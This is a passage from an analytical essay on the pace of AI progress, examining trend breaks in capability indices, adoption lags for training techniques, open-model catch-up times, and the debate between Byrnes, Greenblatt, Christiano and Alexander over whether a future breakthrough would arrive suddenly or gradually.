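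The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that had the highest score to date when they were released. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, which fitted best at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 85 percent faster. Epoch AI rounds this to 90 percent.

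The exact size and date of the speedup are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the later pace is 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace, and the interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024. On one standard criterion, two lines fitted better than one in about 90 percent of resampled datasets, and on a stricter criterion they did so in 80 percent. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a curve that speeds up smoothly.

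The *Rosetta Stone* study also found a break in April 2024, when the pace increased 1.95-fold, but it adds little independent support because it uses largely the same data and method. In simulated data with no acceleration, its method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a more independent measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Epoch AI finds that growth in this measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues report that METR itself found the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 75 percent increase in pace.

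None of these measures isolates training efficiency, because a model's score also rises when its developer uses more training compute or has it generate more reasoning before answering.

### Why a breakthrough could look like a steeper slope

A breakthrough produces a clear jump in the trend only if the first model to use it gets most of the gain. Reasoning models did not fit this pattern, because they kept improving quickly after their first release. On the Epoch AI index, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record of 136.4 in September 2024, o1 reached 142.3 in December, and o3 reached 146.8 the following April.

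Developers started with little reinforcement learning and could keep increasing it. According to Epoch AI's notes, this phase used about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training for o3, and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. While that share is growing, each new model gets more of the benefit, so the invention makes the trend steeper for a few years. This effect should shrink once reinforcement learning grows no faster than the rest of training.

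The way Epoch AI fitted its lines also rules out a step, because the two lines have to meet. The published scores make it possible to test the alternative. Suppose the index rose at a constant 8.8 points a year and also jumped by 7 points on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This fits the 17 records almost as well as the bent line. On the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters and where lower is better, the jump gets 44.2, the bent line 43.6 and a single straight line 48.8. (Counting the date of the jump as a free choice raises its figure to 46.2.)

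A jump of 7 points is also plausible. The *Rosetta Stone* study estimates that using ten times the training compute adds roughly 7 to 11 points on the index, and Ho and Berg estimate that the gain from reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. Seventeen records are too few to show whether the index's trend changed slope, jumped or did some of both.

### How much of the acceleration came from reasoning models

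The break's timing is a poor match for OpenAI's release of its first reasoning models in September 2024. The best estimate is five months before the release, and the 90 percent interval ends in August, a few weeks before it. But a jump in September could produce an earlier estimated break, because the second line has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. The break also follows an unusually slow year after GPT-4, when the index rose only from 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in April 2024.

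The scores of ordinary models are stronger evidence. A line through the nine records set before September 2024 predicts a score of about 137 for February 2025 and 138 for April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 in those months, neither of them a reasoning model, and they scored 137.2 and 137.4. So OpenAI's ordinary models were still on the old trend, while o3 was nine points above it. (OpenAI may have put less effort into ordinary models by then, which would make the contrast too large.)

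METR's results are less clear-cut. The longest time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 18.7 minutes in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, reached 22.2 minutes in September, but a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still an ordinary model, reached 29.6 minutes a month later. The margins of error overlap widely, but ordinary models were clearly improving fast on these tasks too. From December 2024, when o1 reached 39.2 minutes, reasoning models set every new record through 2025. Reasoning models probably explain most of the faster progress in 2025, but not why progress sped up in the spring of 2024, if it did.

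## Whether the lags are getting shorter

RMSNorm took more than three years to become standard in large language models, SwiGLU three years, rotary embedding about two years and grouped-query attention six months. They were published in that order, so the lag seems to have fallen sharply within four years, but the decline among the first three reflects only their publication dates, because all three became standard in the same month, when Meta released LLaMA.

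Recent lags also look short for a more general reason. An invention has no measured lag until somebody adopts it, so the only techniques from two years ago with a lag on record are those that developers adopted within two years. Suppose that researchers publish three techniques at the start of every second year, and that developers always adopt one after one year, one after three and one after eight. An analyst who collects the data at the end of 2026 would find this:

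| Published at the start of | Lags on record (years) | Average on record | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1, 3, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2018 | 1, 3, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The measured lag falls from four years to one even though adoption has not sped up. The measurement leaves out techniques that developers have not yet adopted, which statisticians call *right-censored* cases. One remedy is to compare techniques at the same age. In every row, developers adopted a third of the techniques within two years, so the false trend disappears. Another is to include the unadopted techniques and record each lag as "at least" the number of years since invention, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

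Sparse attention, the second of two attention methods DeepSeek introduced, spread faster than the first, latent attention. Within 14 months of each method's introduction, five other developers had released models with sparse attention and one had released a model with latent attention. The recorded lags are 5 to 13 months for sparse attention and 14, 19 and 21 months for latent attention, but these aren't comparable. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in September 2025, so a developer that takes 19 months to adopt it won't appear in the record until April 2027. Sparse attention may also have spread faster simply because it was worth more to developers whose models handle very long texts.

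### Two centuries of adoption

The longest record of adoption lags covers countries, not AI developers. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. They estimated that countries began using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. They also found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so lags began shrinking long before computers.

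Comin and Hobijn inferred most arrival dates indirectly. The use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then slows down, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. The method often failed. They dropped a little under a third of the estimates because these dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention.

Their data ended in 2003, which left out some slow technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies. They date personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars all to 1973. The first two took 14 years on average to reach a country, and electric cars took 37. Anyone who averaged the inventions of 1973 in data ending in 2003 would get 14 years, because electric cars would be missing. With electric cars included, the average is about 22 years. Solar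 power, which they date to 1954, took 56 years. (Electric cars are much older than 1973, so the starting date is debatable here too.)

The downward trend remains after these additions. Fink and colleagues find that the lag is about 67 percent shorter for a technology invented a century later. Their estimate for advanced economies alone implies a drop of about half. These declines work out to about 10 percent and 7 percent per decade. AI developers probably resemble the advanced economies more than the average country, so the historical trend by itself would have shortened their lags only slightly since AlexNet.

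Fink and colleagues find that lags fall much faster for technologies invented after 1990, by 5.7 percent for each later year of invention. But that estimate is based on only three generations of mobile networks, each of which could reuse much of the equipment and know-how of the one before. The data also end in 2023, so the longest measurable lag for 4G, which dates from 2009, is 14 years.

A country can also start using a technology early and still use little of it. Developing economies use the technologies in the study 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones reached developing economies sooner but had a larger gap in intensity of use. A shorter lag to first use therefore doesn't guarantee that widespread use follows faster.

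### From o1 to open reasoning models

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The first version of R1 didn't quite match o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to close such gaps.

They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose a different set of benchmarks for each. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100, scaled the other results in proportion, and averaged the scores across benchmarks. Then they measured how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model.

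| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated R1 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. The last drop is smaller, from 8.5 months to 4.8 or 6, a decrease of 44 or 29 percent. The result also depends heavily on the choice of starting model. By their own scores, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. That happened in the early scaling era, for which the table gives 17 months.

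The frontier was also moving faster. At the pace Epoch AI measured before April 2024, it would rise by about 12 points on Epoch's capabilities index in 17 months. At the later pace, it would rise by 11 points in 8.5 months. So between the first two eras, open models caught up in half the time but were about as far behind in capability. In the third era, the capability gap also seems to have narrowed, to 6 to 8 points.

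Developers may match a model's benchmark score well before they match its usefulness, since they can train on tasks very similar to a public benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though an open model, Kimi K3, may score higher on their own composite. Ding, who studied the limits of sparse attention, says open models have fallen further behind since mid-2026, so Cloutier and colleagues' figures, which are from August 2026, may date from when the gap was near its narrowest.

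Counting from release also leaves out the time a lab spends with a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. News of OpenAI's first reasoning prototype came out in November 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek released R1. The four-month lag counts only from the release of OpenAI's reasoning product, and DeepSeek had probably begun similar research before then.

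Frontier models are also being released more often, which makes progress at the frontier smoother. Cloutier and colleagues put the average time between releases by the leading laboratories at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. If research improved efficiency by a steady 2.7× a year, each release would be about 79 percent more efficient than the last in the first era, 39 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third. However, many recent releases are probably existing models with further training, so a new pre-training technique may not be used until several releases later.

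### How long scientists use a model

Scientists cite the models they use, so their papers are a good record of model use. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 across more than 108,000 papers. In about 22,500 of those papers, researchers used a model in their work instead of just mentioning it.

For each model, Trišović fitted a parabola to the number of papers using it each year. The top of the parabola gives the time to peak use, and the width at half that height gives the model's lifespan. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27 percent shorter and the lifespan 23 percent shorter. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent findings.

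Models whose use was still rising have no measurable peak yet. Trišović left them out as right-censored, which is the step that creates the false trend in the invented example. Only three models were in this group, so leaving them out can't have changed much. The length of the record is a bigger concern:

| Release year | Years of data | Fitted peak (years after release) | Peak as a share of the record |
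|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | 57% |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 57% |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | 58% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |

In most years, the peak falls a little past the middle of the record, however long the record is. A model counts as having peaked only if its fitted peak lies inside the record, so a 2023 model can't show a peak at four years. If the peak always came at the same fraction of the record, shorter records alone would make it come 19 percent earlier with each release year. The fitted peaks in the table come 22 percent earlier with each release year.

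Trišović tested for this kind of error by keeping only models observable for at least four years. Time to peak then fell by 18 percent a year, compared with 27 percent before the restriction. Trišović argues that the decline would have shrunk towards zero if it were an artefact. But the remaining models still have records of different lengths, so the test would not remove an artefact of record length.

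Comparing models at the same age gives better evidence that turnover sped up. On the fitted curves, use of the 2019 models rose by about a fifth of its peak level between their second and third years, while use of the 2023 models fell by about two fifths. Some of that fall may come from the database's delay in adding new papers, which would lower the count for 2025, the last year in the record and the third year for the 2023 models. Lifespans have probably shortened, but by less than the headline figures.

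*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of over half a million papers, seems to point the other way. The typical model was at least three years old when a paper using it came out. The average age was 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry and 6.0 in physics. The two studies can both be right. The earlier one covers all kinds of AI models, and vision models, many of them old, made up 62 percent of the use. It also measures the age of the models scientists use, which stays high if a few old models remain popular after most have fallen out of use. And a paper can appear long after the researchers chose their model.

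The earlier study also shows scientists falling behind in model size. In 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average model developers built. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used, even though the models scientists used had grown 4.1-fold on average since 2022. None of this directly affects training efficiency, since a model takes the same compute to train whether physicists use it after one year or six.

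### Budgets, shared code and AI agents

Larger research budgets should shorten the wait for methods that show their advantage only at scale. If a method needs 50 times the compute of today's largest affordable test to show its advantage, researchers wait about 2.4 years if the compute they can afford for a test grows 5× a year, and 1.7 years if it grows 10×.

Shared code helps later methods more than it helps the first of their kind. PyTorch took ten months to include FlashAttention but six to include FlashAttention-2, which could directly replace the first version. Developers who had already built systems for mixture-of-experts models could likewise adopt DeepSeek-V3's design without starting again.

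AI agents now do some of the engineering themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much its coding agents were speeding up research inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks without human help when those tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

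Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. By Lamb's rule of thumb, techniques that require changes to serving and distributed systems have the longest lags. The agents were therefore weak at some of the work that seems to hold techniques back longest. (The rates are rising quickly, so this may not last.)

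Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled much of that work. People still chose the priorities and decided what to scale up, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

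Agents have also had some success with low-level code. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, had made a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23 percent faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of agents that finds the causes of slowdowns in ChatGPT and then repairs them, a step OpenAI's engineers call "the hard part".

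These cases show agents improving code for methods that developers already use. To shorten an adoption lag, agents would have to make a new method fast enough to try, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do this. Even if they do it well, engineering is only part of the wait. If engineering takes up 12 months of a 24-month lag and agents make it three times as fast, the lag falls to 16 months, and no speedup in engineering alone could bring it below 12.

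### Testing costs, secrecy and specialised chips

Some lags could get longer. Developing a typical technique takes more and more compute, and convincing tests have to be run closer to the scale of the training run they inform. When one training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer has good reason to test a new component thoroughly before including it.

The leading laboratories also publish less about their methods than they once did, but that doesn't always slow rivals down. OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but rivals could see that longer reasoning worked and knew what to aim for. Cloutier and colleagues add that developers can learn from a closed model by training on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Secrecy probably lengthens the lag most for small savings, such as a technique that makes training 20 percent cheaper, because outsiders can't see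 them in the finished product.

Specialised chips could have a similarly uneven effect. A method built from large matrix multiplications can run on existing AI chips straight away, but Hooker argues that other methods may go years without a suitable chip. As chips become more closely adapted to the transformer, its variants may spread faster while alternatives to it spread more slowly. A record of successful techniques would mostly contain the variants, so it would show lags falling even if the alternatives were not spreading.

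### The time needed to retrain

Adopting a better pre-training method usually means training a new model, which took about three months for a leading model in early 2025. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Tom Davidson asks how much this wait would slow progress if AI took over all AI research and each improvement helped it find the next. The argument is rough, as Davidson stresses, but simple:

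1. Without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. (The true number could be as low as two or above ten.)
2. With retraining, doubling the overall pace also requires training runs to take half as long.
3. A developer can halve the length of a run by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute.
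4. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

The delay matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If one doubling were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two.

Davidson also ran a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day training run and efficiency doubling roughly every month. In this simulation, retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long, for example 16 months instead of 5. If the initial run takes 30 days, the acceleration takes about twice as long. These delays are longer than in the first calculation because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research, whereas the first calculation assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up.

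Developers can improve a finished model with better prompts, better tools, cheaper ways to run it and perhaps some further training, without waiting for a new model. As developers get more of their gains this way, the average lag could fall even if pre-training techniques take as long as ever to come into use.

A fixed wait also holds back more progress as research speeds up. If efficiency grows 2.7× a year, three months of research improves it by 28 percent. The gain is 78 percent if efficiency grows 10× a year, and eightfold if it doubles every month. A developer that settles its design before each three-month run, and trains one model after another, would release models whose efficiency differs by at least those factors. Its progress would be much less smooth than today even though its lags would be no longer.

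### Which stages have sped up

The evidence differs too much between the stages for a single answer.

| Stage | Likely change in the lag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workable version | Unclear | There are too few cases, and no count of the failures |
| Software and hardware | Shorter for methods that suit existing chips | Shared code and some help from agents, but new chips still take years |
| Training at scale | Mixed | Releases are more frequent, but tests cost more and training still takes time |
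| Adoption by other developers | Shorter | Sparse attention spread faster than latent attention at the same age, and open models have caught up sooner |
| Use by the public | Probably shorter | Scientists seem to move on from each model sooner, although they still use old ones |

The evidence of shortening is strongest for the lag between first use and standard use, so slow adoption probably smooths the average model's progress less than it did a few years ago.

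Gains that depend on scale still arrive only as fast as developers can build larger training runs. Agents can speed up the coding, but larger runs also need more chips and electricity. This delay would not apply if, as some argue, runs are already large enough for a new method to deliver its full gain at once.

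## Whether the next breakthrough would also arrive gradually

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up training runs, which developers have now done. If somebody invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it a full-size training run.

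Alexander is responding to people who think large language models (LLMs) can't lead to human-level AI and conclude that it must be far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a wait that has lasted T years will last at least t more with probability T/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the median wait for something as important is another nine years, and there is a 25 percent chance that it comes within three.

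Alexander doesn't expect a jump, however. Laboratories won't risk a new method while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, the laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress would then continue from where LLMs left off, at the same rate.

The two halves of this argument don't fit together well. If a new method's advantage grows with compute and laboratories ignore it for years, they get the whole advantage at once when they switch. Progress would continue at the old rate only if the new method happened to be about as good as an LLM at the scale laboratories had reached by then.

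The history also only partly supports the claim about scaling. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper 35 months after the transformer paper, and ChatGPT followed 30 months later. Researchers spent some of those 30 months on other inventions, such as training chatbots with human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark.

Training compute rose nearly 14,000-fold in the first period, between the larger 2017 transformer and GPT-3, while Moore's law would have given less than a factor of three. Most of the increase must therefore have come from spending more money and using more chips, rather than from waiting for better ones. OpenAI presumably spent more because each model's results made the next one look worth the money. Developers would need similar evidence before spending that much on a new method.

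### A method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes, who attributes much of the measured progress since 2018 to the switch from LSTMs, expects the next breakthrough to arrive more abruptly. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at essentially everything. Byrnes thinks that would take a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, which nobody has found yet. Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, since a single design, specified by a fairly small genome, was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers.

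Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute of a leading 2022 run. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. Byrnes doesn't rule out that this could happen within a single training run.

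On this view, most of the work on a new method happens while hardly anyone is paying attention. The method attracts little money until it can do something LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a great deal. It would therefore take a long time to come into use and then spread very quickly. Byrnes challenges anyone who expects smooth progress to name a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work.

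The size of the claim is easier to see as a compute-equivalent gain. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model took a little over 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a brain-like method did better with 2 × 10²², its gain over today's methods would be more than 15,000×. Estimates of the transformer's gain at 2017 compute run from 7× to 77×. (If LLMs can't get there with any amount of compute, as Byrnes believes, the gain has no finite value at all.)

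Nothing in the record of AI training comes close to that. But the record contains only methods that people have found, and Byrnes's argument depends on one that is still undiscovered. Byrnes tentatively expects it to arrive in 5 to 25 years.

### The argument from worse versions

The best-known case for gradual progress comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The argument has two steps:

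1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.

Alexander summarised the first step in an earlier essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*: if you can build a cool thing now, you could probably have built a slightly less cool one a bit earlier. Investors would also have had reason to fund the earlier one. If an AI that could take over the world is worth an enormous investment, then six months earlier it would have been worth investing half as much in an AI that could only transform the world. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception.

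Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden transition, accepts that precursors nearly always exist but denies that they have nearly the same effect as the breakthroughs they precede. The year before Bitcoin, nobody ran a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go-playing ability.

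Yudkowsky also points out that the slightly worse AI may not persuade a board to invest $100 million in scaling up. This objection matters most for training efficiency. A small improvement in results can lead to a huge increase in budget, so the next model may be far better even if the research behind it advanced steadily.

Diffusion models give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Worse versions existed for five years, as Christiano would predict. Those versions had no effect on the record for generating photographs, which is what Yudkowsky would predict. When diffusion overtook GANs on CIFAR-10, its first lead was at most 3 percent.

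Christiano has since described this as the normal pattern. A method that improves faster usually starts out worse than the old one, then overtakes it and speeds up progress for a while, so the trend gets steeper instead of jumping. One objection is that a second-place method gets little investment, so it can improve very quickly once investors switch to it. Alexander's point about existing compute strengthens this objection, because there is now much more compute to move to a new method.

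### Greenblatt's case for a slower arrival

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies Christiano's reasoning to a new paradigm. The first version would be weak, and developers would combine it with LLMs, so its early gains would blend into the existing trend. The new paradigm would also work first at very large scale. Greenblatt expects that somebody with a huge cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

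A simple core idea doesn't imply quick development either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, yet getting them to their present level took years of research. Compute efficiency might be the slow bottleneck that Byrnes asks for. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, and Greenblatt thinks closing that gap would take a while.

Byrnes doubts that blending would work. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes suspects that adding imitation would hinder it. Greenblatt replies that developers would find some way to use human data, because that would get them results sooner.

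Much of this disagreement depends on how large a training run has to be before the method first works. Greenblatt estimates that a Go program needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled human play to a level far beyond any human. If a new method reached the skilled human level in a run a thousandth the size of today's largest, developers could increase its compute by that much with chips they already own. If it reached that level only in the largest run anyone could afford, the same increase would take two to three and a half years, with training compute growing 5× a year.

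Greenblatt doesn't dismiss a sudden breakthrough, and gives two rough probabilities:

- About 10 percent that a breakthrough over the course of a month leads to very powerful AI, starting from well below that level.
- About 40 percent that very powerful AI emerges when a shift in methods, less than a year old, has made progress substantially faster for a possibly short period.

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden jump will produce at least two years' worth of overall AI progress. Two years of progress is perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt thinks that more compute, more researchers and more automation all make such a jump more likely, and that people working on AI safety tend to underrate it. Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance to the scenario closest to Byrnes's, in which a small team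 with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there.

These are one person's judgements, and Greenblatt calls some of them unstable. They are also about very powerful AI, not training efficiency, so a tenfold saving in compute could arrive overnight without either of the first two coming true.

### Six years of growth or one large run

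An invented example shows how much existing compute could matter. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the largest runs of 2026 take about 1,000 times that, so training compute grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Suppose a new method has a gain of 2 over current methods at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and a gain of 20 at 3 × 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by about 2.15, as in the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM.

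Developers who invented the method when budgets were small would get a gain of 2 from their first model. Rising budgets would then multiply the gain by 1.47 every year, so it would reach 20 after six years. Developers who invented the method today and used it to train a full-size model would get the gain of 20 from their first model.

In an intermediate case, developers use today's full budget, but the first version wastes about 82 percent of its compute because it is badly tuned. This cuts the gain tenfold, to 2, because the method's advantage also shrinks with less useful compute. If developers steadily fix the tuning over the next two years, the gain grows by 3.2× a year. The table shows yearly efficiency growth in each case, assuming everything else improves efficiency by 2.7× a year.

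| Years after the first large model | Budgets rise over six years | Today's budget at once | Today's budget, weak first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4× | 54× | 5.4× |
| 1 | 4.0× | 2.7× | 8.5× |
| 2 | 4.0× | 2.7× | 8.5× |
| 3 to 6 | 4.0× a year | 2.7× a year | 2.7× a year |

The total is the same in every column. The last two columns assume that budgets stay at today's level. If budgets kept growing, the gain would too. A year at 54× would stand out even in very noisy data. The weak first version instead produces a steep stretch of about three years, which could be mistaken for a faster trend.

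Even if the method arrived suddenly, its 20-fold gain would bring forward only one year of growth in effective compute, which includes the effect of larger budgets. Greenblatt's figure of 400-fold in two years implies that effective compute grows 20-fold a year. Measured against efficiency progress alone, at 2.7× a year, the same gain equals three years. A jump of the size to which Greenblatt gives a 10 percent chance would need a 400-fold gain.

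Developers would probably test the method in smaller runs first, but those tests wouldn't necessarily make public progress more gradual. With a tenth of today's budget, the new method has a 9.3-fold gain, so the resulting model has slightly less effective compute than the best existing one. A laboratory would have little reason to release it. The frontier would stay the same during all the smaller tests, then rise 20-fold with the full-size run.

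### The waits that existing compute leaves in place

Even when the chips are available, researchers still have to get a method to work. Greenblatt told Patel that training a model to reason step by step would probably have given interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, four years before o1, if someone had scaled it up and done it well. But researchers had easier improvements to pursue, and the training depended on many small settings that were hard to get right. Plentiful compute also helps with this problem, because a large experiment can succeed even when some settings are slightly wrong.

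Software could also delay a new method, which might run slowly on today's clusters, as mixture-of-experts did at first. Byrnes expects researchers to solve this early, since nobody would choose a year-long run if a few months of programming could shorten it drastically. That is plausible for a method that fits on a few chips, but one that needs a whole cluster would also need code for communication between chips, which took years to develop for mixture-of-experts.

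Small tests can mislead developers even when the code is good. At GPT-3's scale, the badly tuned version in the example looks five times less efficient than current methods. It matches them only at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the largest compute budget. A laboratory would have to use that much compute to find out that the method was no worse than what it already had.

Deciding to commit to a full-size training run may be the hardest step to speed up. According to Greenblatt, people at OpenAI found GPT-4.5, a very large model, somewhat disappointing, and there are rumours of other big runs that went badly. Developers have responded partly by working with smaller models, which they can train more often and learn from faster. Greenblatt also expects AI agents to struggle most with judgements about large experiments, because developers can run only a few. Alexander's argument applies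 only to a laboratory willing to take such a risk, and Alexander accepts that laboratories won't be willing while LLMs keep improving.

These four delays make an overnight transformation less likely, but they don't smooth progress as much as Greenblatt's side of the argument requires. All four could come before the first full-size model, and then they would only postpone the jump. The gain arrives gradually only if developers keep making repairs from one large model to the next, or increase their use of the method in steps.

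Reasoning models are the best recent evidence that this can happen. The leading laboratories had enough compute in 2024 to use far more on reinforcement learning than they did, but they increased the amount over several models. The spread from o1-mini to o3 lasted seven months, much less than the six years in the example.

### What the first year would show

If someone finds a method as important as the transformer, the size of the first impressive training run will be an early clue. A run close to the largest in the world would support Greenblatt's view, especially if the model was part LLM. A system that used less compute than GPT-3, contained no LLM and did important work that LLMs couldn't would strongly support Byrnes's view.

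The time between the first convincing small result and the first full-size model would test Alexander's claim about compute. A gap of a few months would mean that scaling up was no longer the main delay. A gap of two or three years would suggest that one of the other delays was responsible, and the laboratory's own account might show which one.

Later models would matter as much as the first in judging whether the breakthrough arrived gradually. Suppose the second and third large models used about as much compute as the first, but matching each one's performance with its predecessor's methods would have taken much more. Developers would then still be improving a weak first version, as Greenblatt expects. If the first model already had nearly all the gain, the breakthrough would have arrived suddenly, at least in public.

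Byrnes predicts both a large first step and rapid progress after it, with the method going from useful to superintelligent within about two years and with little additional research. A method that beat LLMs by a wide margin and then improved at an ordinary pace would count against both Byrnes's view and Greenblatt's.

Outsiders who saw only finished products could easily misjudge a new method's prospects. A first model with a gain of 2 might come from a weak version of the method trained at full size or from a good version trained on a thousandth of the budget. In the example, the weak version needs two years of repairs, while the good one needs only a larger run on existing chips. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know the training compute and compare the method with a well-tuned LLM at several sizes.
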